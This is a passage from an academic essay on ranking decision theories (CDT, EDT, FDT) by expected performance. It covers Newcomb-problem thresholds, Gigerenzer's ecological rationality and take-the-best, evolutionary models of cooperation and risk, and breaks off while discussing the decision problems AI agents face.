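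The theory still faces the dispute about scoring. The colon in the formula stands for the connection between a strategy and a world, and Meacham leaves open whether this connection is causal or evidential. On the evidential reading, the theory would recommend against smoking in the smoking lesion, so Greene adopts the causal one. But then it recommends one-boxing only if the agent initially thinks it likely enough that she is located before the prediction. Greene imagines a prediction made at noon on July 1, 2017. Moving the prediction closer to the earliest time at which the agent might be located lowers that probability and can change the recommendation from one-boxing to two-boxing, even though having a theory that recommends one-boxing still earns as much as before.

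Updateless decision theory, which Demski defends, likewise gives the best procedure only relative to a prior that the agent must supply. CDT and EDT need only her current beliefs (and, for CDT, her views about causes). Demski considers the need for a prior a real disadvantage, but a small one if we already think of agents as having priors. One difficulty is deciding which mathematical truths the prior should include. Suppose an updateless agent has calculated the millionth digit of pi, and so knows whether a bet on it would win. If her prior leaves the digit open, she may still have to follow a policy that treats the bet as a gamble.

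Ranking theories by the agent's own prior gives different results for different agents. An agent who gives Newcomb's problem 1% of the weight and the smoking lesion 99% expects EDT to beat CDT by 0.01 × $979,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $8,800. Another, who gives Newcomb's problem 0.05% and the smoking lesion the rest, expects EDT to trail by $510. Each has a reason to prefer one theory, but not a reason that would change the other's mind. We could require their priors to be reasonable, but that would take a principle for choosing priors, and equal weights and simplicity weights have the faults already described. If the agents instead revise their weights by studying how often such problems occur, they are no longer choosing a distribution before looking at the world.

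### Reporting a threshold instead

None of these principles gives weights that both sides should accept. But a ranking may be the same under many weights, and we can work out where it changes without deciding which weights are correct.

Suppose a fraction *q* of problems are Newcomb's problem and the rest are medical cases like the smoking lesion, in which an EDT agent gives up $1,000 to avoid bad news. As in the earlier mixture of the two problems, EDT ranks above CDT under theory-level scoring when *q* is above 1/980 (about 0.1%), but CDT ranks higher at every *q* under act-level scoring.

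The threshold also depends on how accurate the predictor is. If she is right with probability *a*, one-boxers average *a* × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. With the medical cases unchanged, EDT has the higher expected payoff when *q* is above 0.001/(2*a* − 1).

| Accuracy of the predictor | EDT's lead in Newcomb's problem | EDT ranks above CDT when *q* exceeds |
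|---|---|---|
| 99% | $979,000 | 0.1% |
| 75% | $499,000 | 0.2% |
| 60% | $199,000 | 0.5% |
| 51% | $19,000 | 5% |

So EDT can rank first even with poor predictors when this much money depends on the prediction. Lowering the stakes makes more difference than lowering the predictor's accuracy. If the opaque box can contain only $10,000, EDT's lead in Newcomb's problem is $8,800 with a 99% accurate predictor, and the threshold rises to 1,000/9,800, or about 10%. Everyday versions of Newcomb's problem may well have stakes closer to these, so they would support EDT less unless they are common.

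According to the tickle defence, an EDT agent who notices her urge to smoke will smoke and lose nothing. If this is true in every medical case, EDT ranks above CDT whenever *q* is above zero. If it is true in 90% of them, the average loss in a medical case falls to $100 and the threshold falls to about 0.01%. Someone unsure whether the defence succeeds can still conclude that EDT ranks higher if she is confident that *q* is well above 0.1%.

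Reporting the threshold requires fewer contested assumptions than defending a particular *q*. Under theory-level scoring with the original payoffs, someone who puts *q* at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% rank the two theories the same way. They need to settle their disagreement only if one of them thinks *q* might be below 0.1%. A causal decision theorist can also accept the calculation without accepting that theory-level scoring is the right test of rationality.

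The same kind of analysis can show that a ranking is fragile. *BenchScope* (2026) examines a ranking of 4,576 language models by their average score on six tests. Moderate changes to the tests' weights changed the winner 19% of the time, and the paper calls the top spot "a weighting convention". The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics test. By comparison, if *q* is really 50%, an estimate would put CDT ahead of EDT only if it were too low by a factor of about 490 or more.

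However, this result is robust only if Newcomb's problem and the medical cases are the only two kinds of problem. Suppose a fraction *m* of problems are mirror problems, which pay people $979,000 for being disposed to two-box. EDT's lead over CDT becomes 979,000(*q* − *m*) − 1,000(1 − *q* − *m*). With *q* at 1% and no mirror problems, EDT leads by $8,800. If *m* is 0.95%, it trails by about $490. If we rely on a threshold for *q* alone, we therefore assume that we have left out no high-stakes problems that favor CDT. We also assume that dollars measure utility, so that one loss of $979,000 is as bad as 979 losses of $1,000.

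Finally, *q* is a fraction of problems, so we must also decide how to count them. The natural way is to count each occasion on which an agent faces a decision. Listing the smoking lesion under ten diseases then makes no difference, because each patient's decision still counts once. But this makes *q* a frequency, and we can't work out from general principles whether it is above or below 0.1%.

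## Ecological rationality: judging decision rules by their environments

In the middle of the twentieth century, Egon Brunswik argued that psychologists who test how well people judge and choose should sample the test situations from daily life, just as they sample the people they study. He called this representative design. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon compared the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors, because he thought that studying only the mind wouldn't explain how people manage to choose well.

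Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues turned these ideas into a research program in the 1990s. They study heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. They also defend ecological rationality, the view that a decision rule is good to the extent that it fits the structure of the environment where it is used. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) explain that researchers in the program judge rules by how accurate and fast they are and how little information they need, not by whether they obey the laws of logic and probability. The program's results are the best available guide to what a ranking of decision theories by expected performance might look like in practice.

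### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a heuristic for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more homeless people per million residents. It relies on cues, which are yes-or-no facts that help to predict the answer. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right city when it is true of only one of the two. The rule has three steps:

1. Look up the most valid cue for both cities.
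2. If it is true of only one city, choose that city and stop.
3. Otherwise, go on to the next most valid cue. If no cues are left, guess.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) applies the rule to 50 American cities, using data published in 1987. The table shows four of the cities and the three most valid cues.

| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
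|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | yes | no | yes | no |
| Few vacant homes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Warm climate | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago does not, so take-the-best picks Los Angeles on that cue, which has a validity of 90%, and ignores the rest. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so the rule moves on to vacant homes and picks Chicago. It stops there and never checks the climate cue, which favors New Orleans. Both picks are correct. However, the rule wrongly picks New York over Chicago because only New York has rent control. With only these cues, it would have to guess between New York and Los Angeles.

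### Twenty real environments

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) tested take-the-best on 20 real data sets, each with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The tasks included predicting house prices, professors' salaries, death rates in cities, rainfall, and drop-out rates at Chicago high schools.

The researchers compared take-the-best with three other methods. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, weights the cues to best fit the known data and adds up the results. Tallying (also called Dawes's rule) counts the cues in favor of each option and ignores differences in their importance. Minimalist works like take-the-best but looks up the cues in random order. The researchers trained each method on half of the objects, then tested it on the same half (fitting) and on the other half (prediction). Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages over all 20 data sets.

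| | Cues looked up | Correct in fitting | Correct in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Multiple regression did best on the data used to fit it but came third on new data, where take-the-best came first while using less than a third of the cues. When Gigerenzer's team asked audiences to predict the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. A Bayesian network, a much more complex model that took days of computing time, beat take-the-best on the same data sets, but by no more than three points.

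The last column has the form of V(T). Each data set is a problem, the percentage of correct answers is the payoff, and all 20 problems have equal weight.

### Why a simple rule can win

Take-the-best uses only some of the information that regression uses, so it may seem odd that it can be more accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain this by dividing a method's average error in prediction into three parts:

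total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose we train a method on many samples from the same environment. Bias is the gap between the true pattern and the average pattern the method learns. Variance measures how much the learned pattern differs from one sample to the next. Noise is randomness that no method can predict. A flexible method can learn almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but it learns accidental features of its sample, which raises its variance.

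Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted temperatures on the other days.

Take-the-best keeps its variance low by ignoring how the cues relate to one another. A "greedy" version, which takes these relationships into account when it orders the cues, fits known data better but predicts the populations of German cities less accurately. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the two versions differ only in the order in which they look up cues.

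The advantage depends on the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton also compared the ordinary and greedy versions in two artificial environments. Each did better in one of them, and in both cases nearly all of the difference came from variance.

### Which structures favor which rules

Gigerenzer and Brighton say the real question about tallying and regression is where each is more accurate, and the program has found partial answers for several rules. The clearest answer applies when each cue outweighs all the later cues combined. Suppose a linear rule, which adds up weighted cues, gives three cues weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If the first cue favors one city, the other two cannot change the choice, because their weights total only 3/8. The second cue likewise outweighs the third. This rule therefore makes the same choices as take-the-best, which decides by the first cue that separates the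 cities. Cue weights have this "noncompensatory" structure in 4 of the 20 data sets, so it can explain only part of the average result.

| Structure of the environment | What does well |
|---|---|
| No cue can be outvoted by the less important ones | Take-the-best matches the best linear rule |
| Few cues for the number of objects | Take-the-best usually beats tallying |
| Very many cues, each somewhat informative | Tallying, because many cues can correct the mistakes of a few |
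| Many small values and a few large ones, as with city populations | QuickEst, which estimates a quantity by ruling out the commonest sizes first |
| Options that disappear over time, as in a mating season | Quickly setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it |

The first row is a theorem about fitting known data, so it does not guarantee better predictions of new cases. One of Gigerenzer and Brighton's artificial environments has exactly this row's structure, yet it is the one in which the greedy version predicts new cases better than take-the-best.

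The best rule also depends on the amount of experience. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalyzed the data set on house prices. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons, but worse after 100. A beginner and an expert in the same housing market might therefore do best with different rules.

### The choice of data sets and rivals

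The 20 data sets were not a random sample of the judgments people make. Todd and Gigerenzer say that 19 were chosen for variety in the numbers of objects and cues, and the other was the set of German cities on which the team had first tested the rule. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, ten of the sets came from a regression textbook, which makes it less likely that the team deliberately picked cases that favored its own heuristics, but textbook examples are still not a representative sample in Brunswik's sense. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) add in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* that researchers who can choose both the task and the environment can always find some heuristic that does well.

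In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried to sample environments more systematically by asking language models to invent thousands of realistic tasks, such as predicting people's weight from the calories they eat. In about 10,000 tasks that involved predicting one quantity from another, roughly 75% of the relationships were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. The researchers found similar statistical patterns in collections of real data. Neural networks they trained on the tasks predicted people's responses in 15 experiments better than several established psychological models did.

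This is some evidence that the invented tasks resemble the ones that shaped human judgment. However, the experiments measured how closely the networks matched people, not how well people do. Sampling problems from text would also be risky for decision theory, because philosophers write about Newcomb's problem far more often than anyone faces it in its pure form.

A method's rank depends as much on its rivals as on the data, and take-the-best finished first only among the methods that Czerlinski and her colleagues entered. Parpart and colleagues constructed a range of methods running from regression to tallying, and a second range that ends in take-the-best. On all 20 data sets, the best method in each range lay between the two ends, using all the information but giving some of it less influence. They conclude that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of the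 environment, and that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) starts from different assumptions and is more favorable to take-the-best, which it derives as the optimal method for a certain kind of agent who is unsure how reliable her cues are.

### Choosing the right rule

Knowing which rules suit which environments helps only someone who can tell which environment she is in. Selectors, the theories that identify the problem first and then switch, faced the same difficulty. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* raises this issue for heuristics, and notes that people tend to use strategies that suit the problem.

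Feedback is one way they could learn to do this. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, in which participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90% of the time for one group, while a rule that weighed all the cues did so for the other. Once participants began receiving feedback, the first group's choices agreed with take-the-best more and more often, and the second group's less and less.

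The best rule for a person may also depend on what she already knows. According to *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (2022), someone who knows how the cues rank in importance should rely on a single cue, someone who knows only which way each cue points should weight them equally, and someone who knows neither should learn a weighted combination. Three experiments supported the prediction that people choose this way.

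But feedback can show which of two rules is better only where they disagree. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* discusses an earlier experiment in which participants learned to judge how poisonous insects were. Take-the-best and a rule that weighed all the cues gave the same answers throughout the training, and most participants ended up relying on a single cue, which had never led to a worse answer. The problem is severe for decision theories, because CDT, EDT and FDT agree about most everyday choices. An agent may therefore learn very little from a lifetime of ordinary feedback about which one to follow in Newcomb's problem.

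### Is a good toolbox too hard to find?

Gigerenzer's program holds that people have an "adaptive toolbox", a collection of heuristics and a way of selecting among them. Its supporters often criticize classical theories of rationality for requiring impossible amounts of computation. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) argues that the toolbox theory has the same problem, because although each heuristic is easy to use, evolution, learning or some other process must first find a set of heuristics that fits the environment.

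Rich and colleagues restate and extend the proof. They describe an environment as a list of situations, each with certain features and satisfactory actions. A heuristic is a short checklist of features, each paired with an action. It picks the action paired with the first feature that is present, or a default action if none is. The selector is a similar checklist that picks a heuristic. A toolbox's ecological rationality is the proportion of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action.

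The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches some minimum proportion. The proof shows that this task is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems. The standard but unproved conjecture that no such methods exist is written P ≠ NP. If it is true, no method can reliably find an adequate toolbox in every environment unless the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the environment. The number of possible toolboxes, about 6 × 10⁸⁶ with 40 features and 10 actions, does not prove the task is hard, because clever methods can search some enormous spaces quickly.

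Lowering the standard does not help, because the result holds for any fixed minimum above zero. The task also remains NP-hard even if we know that an adequate toolbox exists, if there are only two possible actions, or if the environment changes by one small step at a time. A small change in the environment can require completely reorganizing the toolbox, so a process that makes only small improvements may get stuck.

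Rich and colleagues reject the reply that evolution may have been lucky. They argue that luck is a poor explanation for lasting success, just as it would be for a coin that landed tails 100 times in a row. A better reply is that the theorem concerns the hardest environments, and real ones may be easier. Rich and colleagues accept this possibility but think defenders of the toolbox should then say which features of real environments make the search easy. They add that their result leaves open whether people have such a toolbox and does not refute ecological rationality as a standard for judging rules.

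The result is also a weaker objection to comparing known rules. Checking a proposed toolbox against a list of situations is easy, because we only need to count how often it picks a satisfactory action. Ranking CDT, EDT and FDT over an agreed list of problems likewise means checking three candidates. The objection applies more to the hope, raised in the dispute over Agent Simulates Predictor, of *finding* the theory that makes the best trade-offs over all the problems agents will face.

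### From heuristics to decision theories

Take-the-best is a decision procedure, so it does not compete with CDT, EDT or FDT. Someone who follows any of these theories could use it when short of time or data. Decision theorists can borrow the form of the results. Take-the-best's three-point lead over regression is an average over 20 data sets that happened to be available, and different data sets or larger samples could reverse it. But the finding that it matches the best linear rule when each cue outweighs all the lower-ranked cues combined does not depend on how common such environments are.

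We can state results about decision theories in the same way. For example, under theory-level scoring, EDT ranks above CDT when Newcomb's problem makes up more than about 0.1% of a mixture with the smoking lesion. This result describes the structure of an environment, so it holds however often anyone meets Newcomb's problem. A fuller map would cover how accurately others predict the agent, how much depends on their predictions, and whether they reward or penalize particular dispositions. Someone who learned which kind of environment she was in could then use it to find the theory that does best there.

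The comparison is weaker for measuring success. Defenders of regression and of take-the-best agree on how many homeless people each city has, so they agree on which guesses are right. The number does not depend on the guess, and nobody set it by predicting the guess. It therefore makes no difference whether we score individual guesses or the rules that produce them, whereas in Newcomb's problem, which theory ranks higher depends on whether we score individual acts or the rules behind them.

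Success is not always so easy to measure, even within the program. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison of 15 investment methods on seven sets of financial data. The simple rule of dividing money equally among the available funds ranked first on one standard measure of risk-adjusted returns, fifth on another, and second on how little trading it required. An investor can choose among these measures based on what she wants from her money, but causal and evidential decision theorists can want exactly the same things and still disagree about how to score one-boxing.

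Their disagreement reappears when Gigerenzer and Brighton discuss the prisoner's dilemma, played for a known number of rounds. Two players who use tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying each other's last move, can earn more than two players who reason backwards from the last round and conclude that they should always defect. Gigerenzer and Brighton count this as a case where a simpler rule does better. A causal decision theorist could reply that each tit-for-tat player was lucky in her opponent, and would have earned still more by defecting in the last round. To decide between them, we would have to say whether the cooperative opponent is part of the environment, to be held fixed when we compare rules, or part of what a player gains by using tit-for-tat, and a more representative sample of games would not settle that question.

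## Evolution as a source of the problem distribution

Natural selection has already compared ways of making decisions over a vast number of real problems. It weighted each kind of problem by how often our ancestors met it and how much it affected the number of descendants they left, so nobody had to pick the weights. Cooperative partners, like those of tit-for-tat players, also count in a rule's favor whenever animals with that rule tend to have them, whatever the reason. If we could work out which decision theory did best under these conditions, we might have a ranking that doesn't depend on anyone's list of cases.

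### When like meets like

The philosopher Brian Skyrms connected selection to the dispute between CDT and EDT in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). He argued that the theory in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, a form of EDT, is the right framework for studying selection when similar animals tend to interact.

Suppose animals interact in pairs, and each inherits a fixed disposition to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers an animal's fitness (its expected number of offspring) by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If pairs form at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to have a cooperative partner, so defectors' fitness is higher by 1 on average and cooperation dies out.

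If like tends to meet like, we need to know how much more often cooperators have cooperative partners. The usual measure is

r = P(partner cooperates | animal cooperates) − P(partner cooperates | animal defects)

A cooperator's average payoff is 3 times the first probability, minus 1, and a defector's is 3 times the second. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is 3r − 1, so cooperation spreads when r is above 1/3. The table shows the average payoffs when half the population cooperates.

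| r | Cooperators with a cooperative partner | Defectors with a cooperative partner | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Selection favors cooperation when rb > c, where b is the benefit and c is the cost. This is Hamilton's rule, which Skyrms (2002) derives from Jeffrey's formula in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*. The standard value of r is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild, so with these payoffs selection favors cooperation between the siblings but not between the grandparent and grandchild. The animals need not be relatives, because, as William Hamilton pointed out, cooperators might also recognize one another or happen to settle in the same places.

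An animal's choice has no effect on its partner's type. A CDT agent who wanted only offspring of her own would therefore defect, while an EDT agent with the same aim would cooperate whenever r was above 1/3. Selection can thus favor acts that such a CDT agent would reject.

This doesn't show that EDT gives better advice, because selection responds even to correlations that a sensible adviser would ignore. Suppose the lesion in the smoking lesion problem is a gene that causes both smoking and early death. Smokers will leave fewer descendants, and smoking will become rarer along with the gene. But a carrier who gives up smoking lives no longer than one who continues. A separate gene that made people abstain, whether or not they had the lesion, would bring its carriers no benefit and deprive them of the pleasure of smoking.

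### Selecting preferences instead of acts

In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed studying selection indirectly. In their approach, people inherit preferences rather than a fixed move for every game, and they choose whatever best satisfies those preferences. Their choices determine how many offspring they have, and therefore which preferences spread.

Evolution can explain preferences that seem pointless once someone has to act on them. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) shows that people who want to retaliate, even after the harm is done, can have more offspring than people who don't. One reason is that others may know they want to retaliate and avoid provoking them. In earlier models, selection favors pure selfishness when people meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences.

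Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, keep preferences private but allow like to meet like. They find that selection favors a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality they associate with Immanuel Kant. Write π(x, y) for the offspring a person gets by doing x when her partner does y. Her utility is then

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first part is the payoff she actually gets, and the second is the payoff she would get if her partner made the same choice. κ is the weight she gives to this moral consideration. In the example with benefit 3 and cost 1, cooperating lowers the first payoff by 1 and raises the second from 0 to 2. Her gain in utility is −(1 − κ) + 2κ = 3κ − 1, so she cooperates when κ is above 1/3.

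The stable value of κ equals r (measured when one of the two types is very rare). Alger and Weibull explain this by considering a rare mutant who does x in a population where everyone else does y. The mutant meets another mutant with probability r and an ordinary member of the population otherwise, so her average number of offspring is (1 − r) × π(x, y) + r × π(x, x). People with κ = r already maximize this number, so a mutant who behaves differently cannot do better.

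Results of this kind depend on which strategies the model allows. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that indirect models usually assume people play an equilibrium given their own preferences. If people can use other strategies, concern for others may no longer be stable. The paper suggests that the cost of learning and carrying out complicated strategies may help explain why such concern exists anyway.

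### The same behavior from different theories

Defenders of FDT might hope that evolution supports their theory, since people often cooperate and refuse to give in to threats. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz agrees that situations like the twin prisoner's dilemma and blackmail have probably been common in our evolutionary history. But he argues that selection could have produced the same behavior by changing what people want.

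A prisoner who follows CDT will stay silent if she cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own. A blackmail victim who follows CDT will refuse to pay if he is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than give in, and people who know this about him will seldom try to blackmail him. Schwarz says that for a world like ours he would build "a CDT agent who cares what happens to others".

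The example with benefit 3 and cost 1 shows how complete the match can be. Each of these agents gains 3r − 1 by her own standard when she cooperates, so all four cooperate when r is above 1/3:

- A selfish EDT agent loses 1, but cooperating raises her probability of receiving 3 by r.
- A selfish FDT agent loses 1, but she thinks there is a chance r that her partner runs the same decision function and will therefore give her 3 if she cooperates.
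- A CDT agent who values her partner's offspring at r times her own loses 1 and gives her partner 3, which is worth 3r to her.
- A CDT agent with Alger and Weibull's preferences and κ = r gains 3r − 1, as calculated above.

Biologists have two ways of calculating fitness that resemble the first and third agents. One counts an animal's offspring, including those it owes to its partners' help. The other counts the effects of the animal's behavior on its own offspring and, weighted by r, on its partners' offspring. Johannes Martens, in *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, agrees that the two methods are mathematically equivalent but argues that only the second clearly separates the causes involved, as CDT does.

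The agents can behave differently when costs and benefits don't simply add up. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, study a game in which two cooperators who meet each get an extra amount d. Suppose r is 1/4. For the altruists (the third kind of agent), mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if d is at least 0.2, and mutual defection is always an equilibrium. For the partly Kantian agents, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if d is at least 0.25, and mutual defection only if d is at most 1. When animals inherit a fixed move, selection eliminates cooperation unless d is above 0.25, and eliminates defection if d is above 1, so the partly Kantian preferences describe the result better. But if d is below 0.2 or between 0.25 and 1, each of these outcomes is an equilibrium either for both kinds of agent or for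 neither, so seeing animals settle on one would not tell us which preferences they had.

The comparison changes again if agents can randomize. Skyrms describes a game between clones in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. A selfish EDT agent who considers only cooperating or defecting for certain will cooperate, because she expects 3 instead of 2. Agents who care equally about themselves and their clones want the highest total, which is 8 when exactly one of them defects. If each cooperates with probability 2/3, neither can raise the expected total by changing her own probability, and they average 3⅓. Selection would therefore favor these altruists over the selfish agents, who get 3. But a selfish EDT agent who can also randomize, and who expects her clone to use the same probability, will choose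 2/3 too.

In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) find the same pattern more generally. They consider two ways to extend Alger and Weibull's preferences to randomized choices. Under one, the moral type sometimes behaves differently from altruists, but altruists can then displace it. Under the other, altruists cannot displace it, but every equilibrium among moral agents is also an equilibrium among altruists.

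Help that goes only one way provides somewhat better evidence. Suppose an animal can feed her younger sister at a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, and already knows whether her older sister fed her. A selfish EDT agent would keep the food, since her choice gives her no useful evidence about what she will receive. An agent who cares about her sister would share it, and selection favors sharing because their relatedness, r, is 1/2. This counts against selfish EDT as an account of what evolved, but not against selfish FDT. A selfish FDT agent may still share because her older sister probably made the same decision by the same method.

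Schwarz's caring CDT agent and an FDT agent would act differently in the original version of Newcomb's problem, because it involves nobody to care about. Schwarz accepts that his agent would take both boxes, but adds that such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. If so, selection had almost no opportunity to favor either agent based on what it would do in them. In the situations that did arise often, the right preferences can make up for a difference in decision theory. They can also do so under any other process that selects on behavior alone, including the training of AI systems.

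A serious problem with using evolution to rank decision theories is that selection may have changed both people's utilities and the way they make decisions at the same time, whereas V(T) compares theories for an agent with fixed utilities. We can learn that some combination of the two was successful without learning how much the decision theory contributed.

### Long-run growth and average payoff

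Selection also combines results differently than V(T) does. Suppose one type of animal triples in a good year and shrinks to 0.3 times its number in a bad year, and good and bad years are equally likely. On average it multiplies by (3 + 0.3)/2 = 1.65 a year. A second type multiplies by 1.05 every year. The first type has the higher average, but a good year and a bad year together leave it with 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 times as many animals. Its long-run growth factor is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95 a year, so it shrinks while the second type spreads.

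After ten good years and ten bad ones, the first type is at 35% of its original size and the second is at 265%. The expected size of the first type after 20 years is more than 22,000 times the original, but nearly all of this comes from rare runs with far more good years than bad. The first type has a 41% chance of being ahead of the second after 20 years, 18% after 100 years and about 0.2% after 1,000.

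This happens because all the animals of the first type have their good and bad years together. If each had its own, about half of them would do well every year, and a large population would reliably grow by a factor of 1.65. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concludes that selection favors people who are less averse to individual risks than to risks everyone shares. If s stands for the conditions that everyone shares in a given year, a type's long-run growth rate is

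Σₛ P(s) × ln(average number of offspring in s)

The averaging inside the brackets removes individual luck but not shared luck, so selection can favor a gamble that is worse for each individual. If each animal has its own coin toss between 2.9 and 0.29, it does slightly worse on average than with a shared toss between 3 and 0.3, but its type grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year instead of shrinking.

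A list of problems, weights and payoffs is therefore not enough to work out which decision theory's followers will multiply. If a single prediction determines what all of a theory's followers receive in a given year, one mistake hurts them all, whereas if each follower faces a separate prediction, only a few suffer in any one year. The long-run growth rate differs between these two cases even though V(T) is the same.

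Economists disagree about how general Robson's result is. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe a rival continuous-time model in which shared and individual risks have the same effect on growth if birth and death rates don't depend on age. When those rates do depend on age, the two kinds of risk usually affect growth differently. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* also distinguishes changes in birth and death rates from disasters that suddenly reduce the population.

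A 2024 experiment by Ryan Oprea and Robalino also gives some support to Robson's prediction. People chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, and earned money for each box unless a laser, fired at a random height, hit the stack. On average they stacked 19.5 boxes when only their own earnings were at stake, and fewer when the same laser also determined what 30 other people earned. The extra caution disappeared when the others tended to win when the chooser lost. The effect was small, and many things besides evolution could have caused it.

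### From leaving descendants to choosing well

V(T) measures payoffs by what the agent wants, and few people want as many descendants as possible. Robson and Robalino explain why what people want differs from reproductive success. Suppose one option gives 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1, while another gives 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1. Someone who tries each once and then commits to whichever gave more offspring, tossing a coin if they tie, ends up with the worse option a third of the time. An inherited liking for the better option avoids this mistake. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* adds that fitness is determined over more than a lifetime, so nobody could use it to guide their choices. People instead want things that tended to lead to descendants, such as food and sex.

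Natural selection can therefore favor a decision theory that makes its followers' lives worse by their own standards. In Schwarz's example about having children, following FDT makes people miserable but would help FDT agents spread.

The problems people face have also changed. Hunter-gatherers typically lived in groups of about 30 that often included relatives. If r was 1/2 in those groups and is 0.1 among strangers in a city, cooperating in the example used to gain 0.5 on average and now loses 0.7. Robson and Robalino argue that selection can build in a response only to problems that last for many generations, and that individuals have to make the choice themselves in other cases. This makes our inherited tendencies a poor guide to unfamiliar problems.

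Even the past weights are hard to recover, because rare disasters can have effects far out of proportion to their frequency. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that only 3% of the population survives. This adds about one percentage point to each person's yearly risk of death, but it lowers the long-run growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that somewhat less than a million years ago, the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000. If events like this shaped how people choose, a few terrible periods may have had more influence than everyday decisions.

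Finally, selection can favor only variants that occur. When Alger and Weibull prove that other preferences are unstable, they assume that for every possible strategy, some type always follows it. In a real population, a poor way of deciding may survive because no better alternative ever appeared. We also don't know whether a mutation could change someone's decision theory without changing much else about them.

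The outcome can also depend on which type was common at the start. If cooperators in Okasha and Martens's game each get an extra 0.5 when they meet each other, with benefit 3, cost 1 and r = 1/4, then cooperation takes over when more than a third of the population already cooperates and dies out when fewer do. Two populations could therefore face the same game equally often and still end up with opposite types, so we could not tell from the survivors alone which type was better suited to the game.

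## Which decision problems artificial agents actually face

Using artificial agents to rank decision theories avoids two of the difficulties with using evolution. First, a developer can try to keep an AI agent's goals fixed and change only how it chooses, whereas natural selection may have changed people's preferences along with the way they decide. Second, a company can log almost everything its agents do, but nobody recorded the problems our ancestors met. Once we specify which agents we mean, we might be able to rank the theories mostly by measurement.

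Whether such measurements are relevant depends on what the ranking is for. Barnett points out in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that someone choosing a theory to program into an AI system can dismiss a problem the system would never face, but someone asking what ideal rationality requires cannot dismiss it for that reason. A ranking by expected performance is more useful to the programmer, who needs to know how often AI agents face the problems on which the theories differ.

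### Are Newcomb-like problems the norm?

In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares argues that most problems people face are Newcomb-like. By his definition, a problem is Newcomb-like whenever information about how someone will decide reaches other people through a channel she does not control, and they act on it. The information only has to be somewhat accurate. For example, people judge one another's trustworthiness from faces, posture and reputation. When Soares worked at Google and needed several team leads to approve a project, he tailored his pitch to what he thought would persuade each of them.

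His clearest example is a job interview. A candidate who knows she will act boldly looks confident when she walks in and gets a job worth $100,000, while one who knows she will act timidly looks shy and gets nothing. If a shy-looking candidate acts boldly, the interviewer laughs at her, which is as bad as losing $10. Once the interview has begun, acting boldly can't change the first impression and might get her laughed at, so CDT recommends timidity. Candidates who foresee that they will reason this way look shy and don't get the job.

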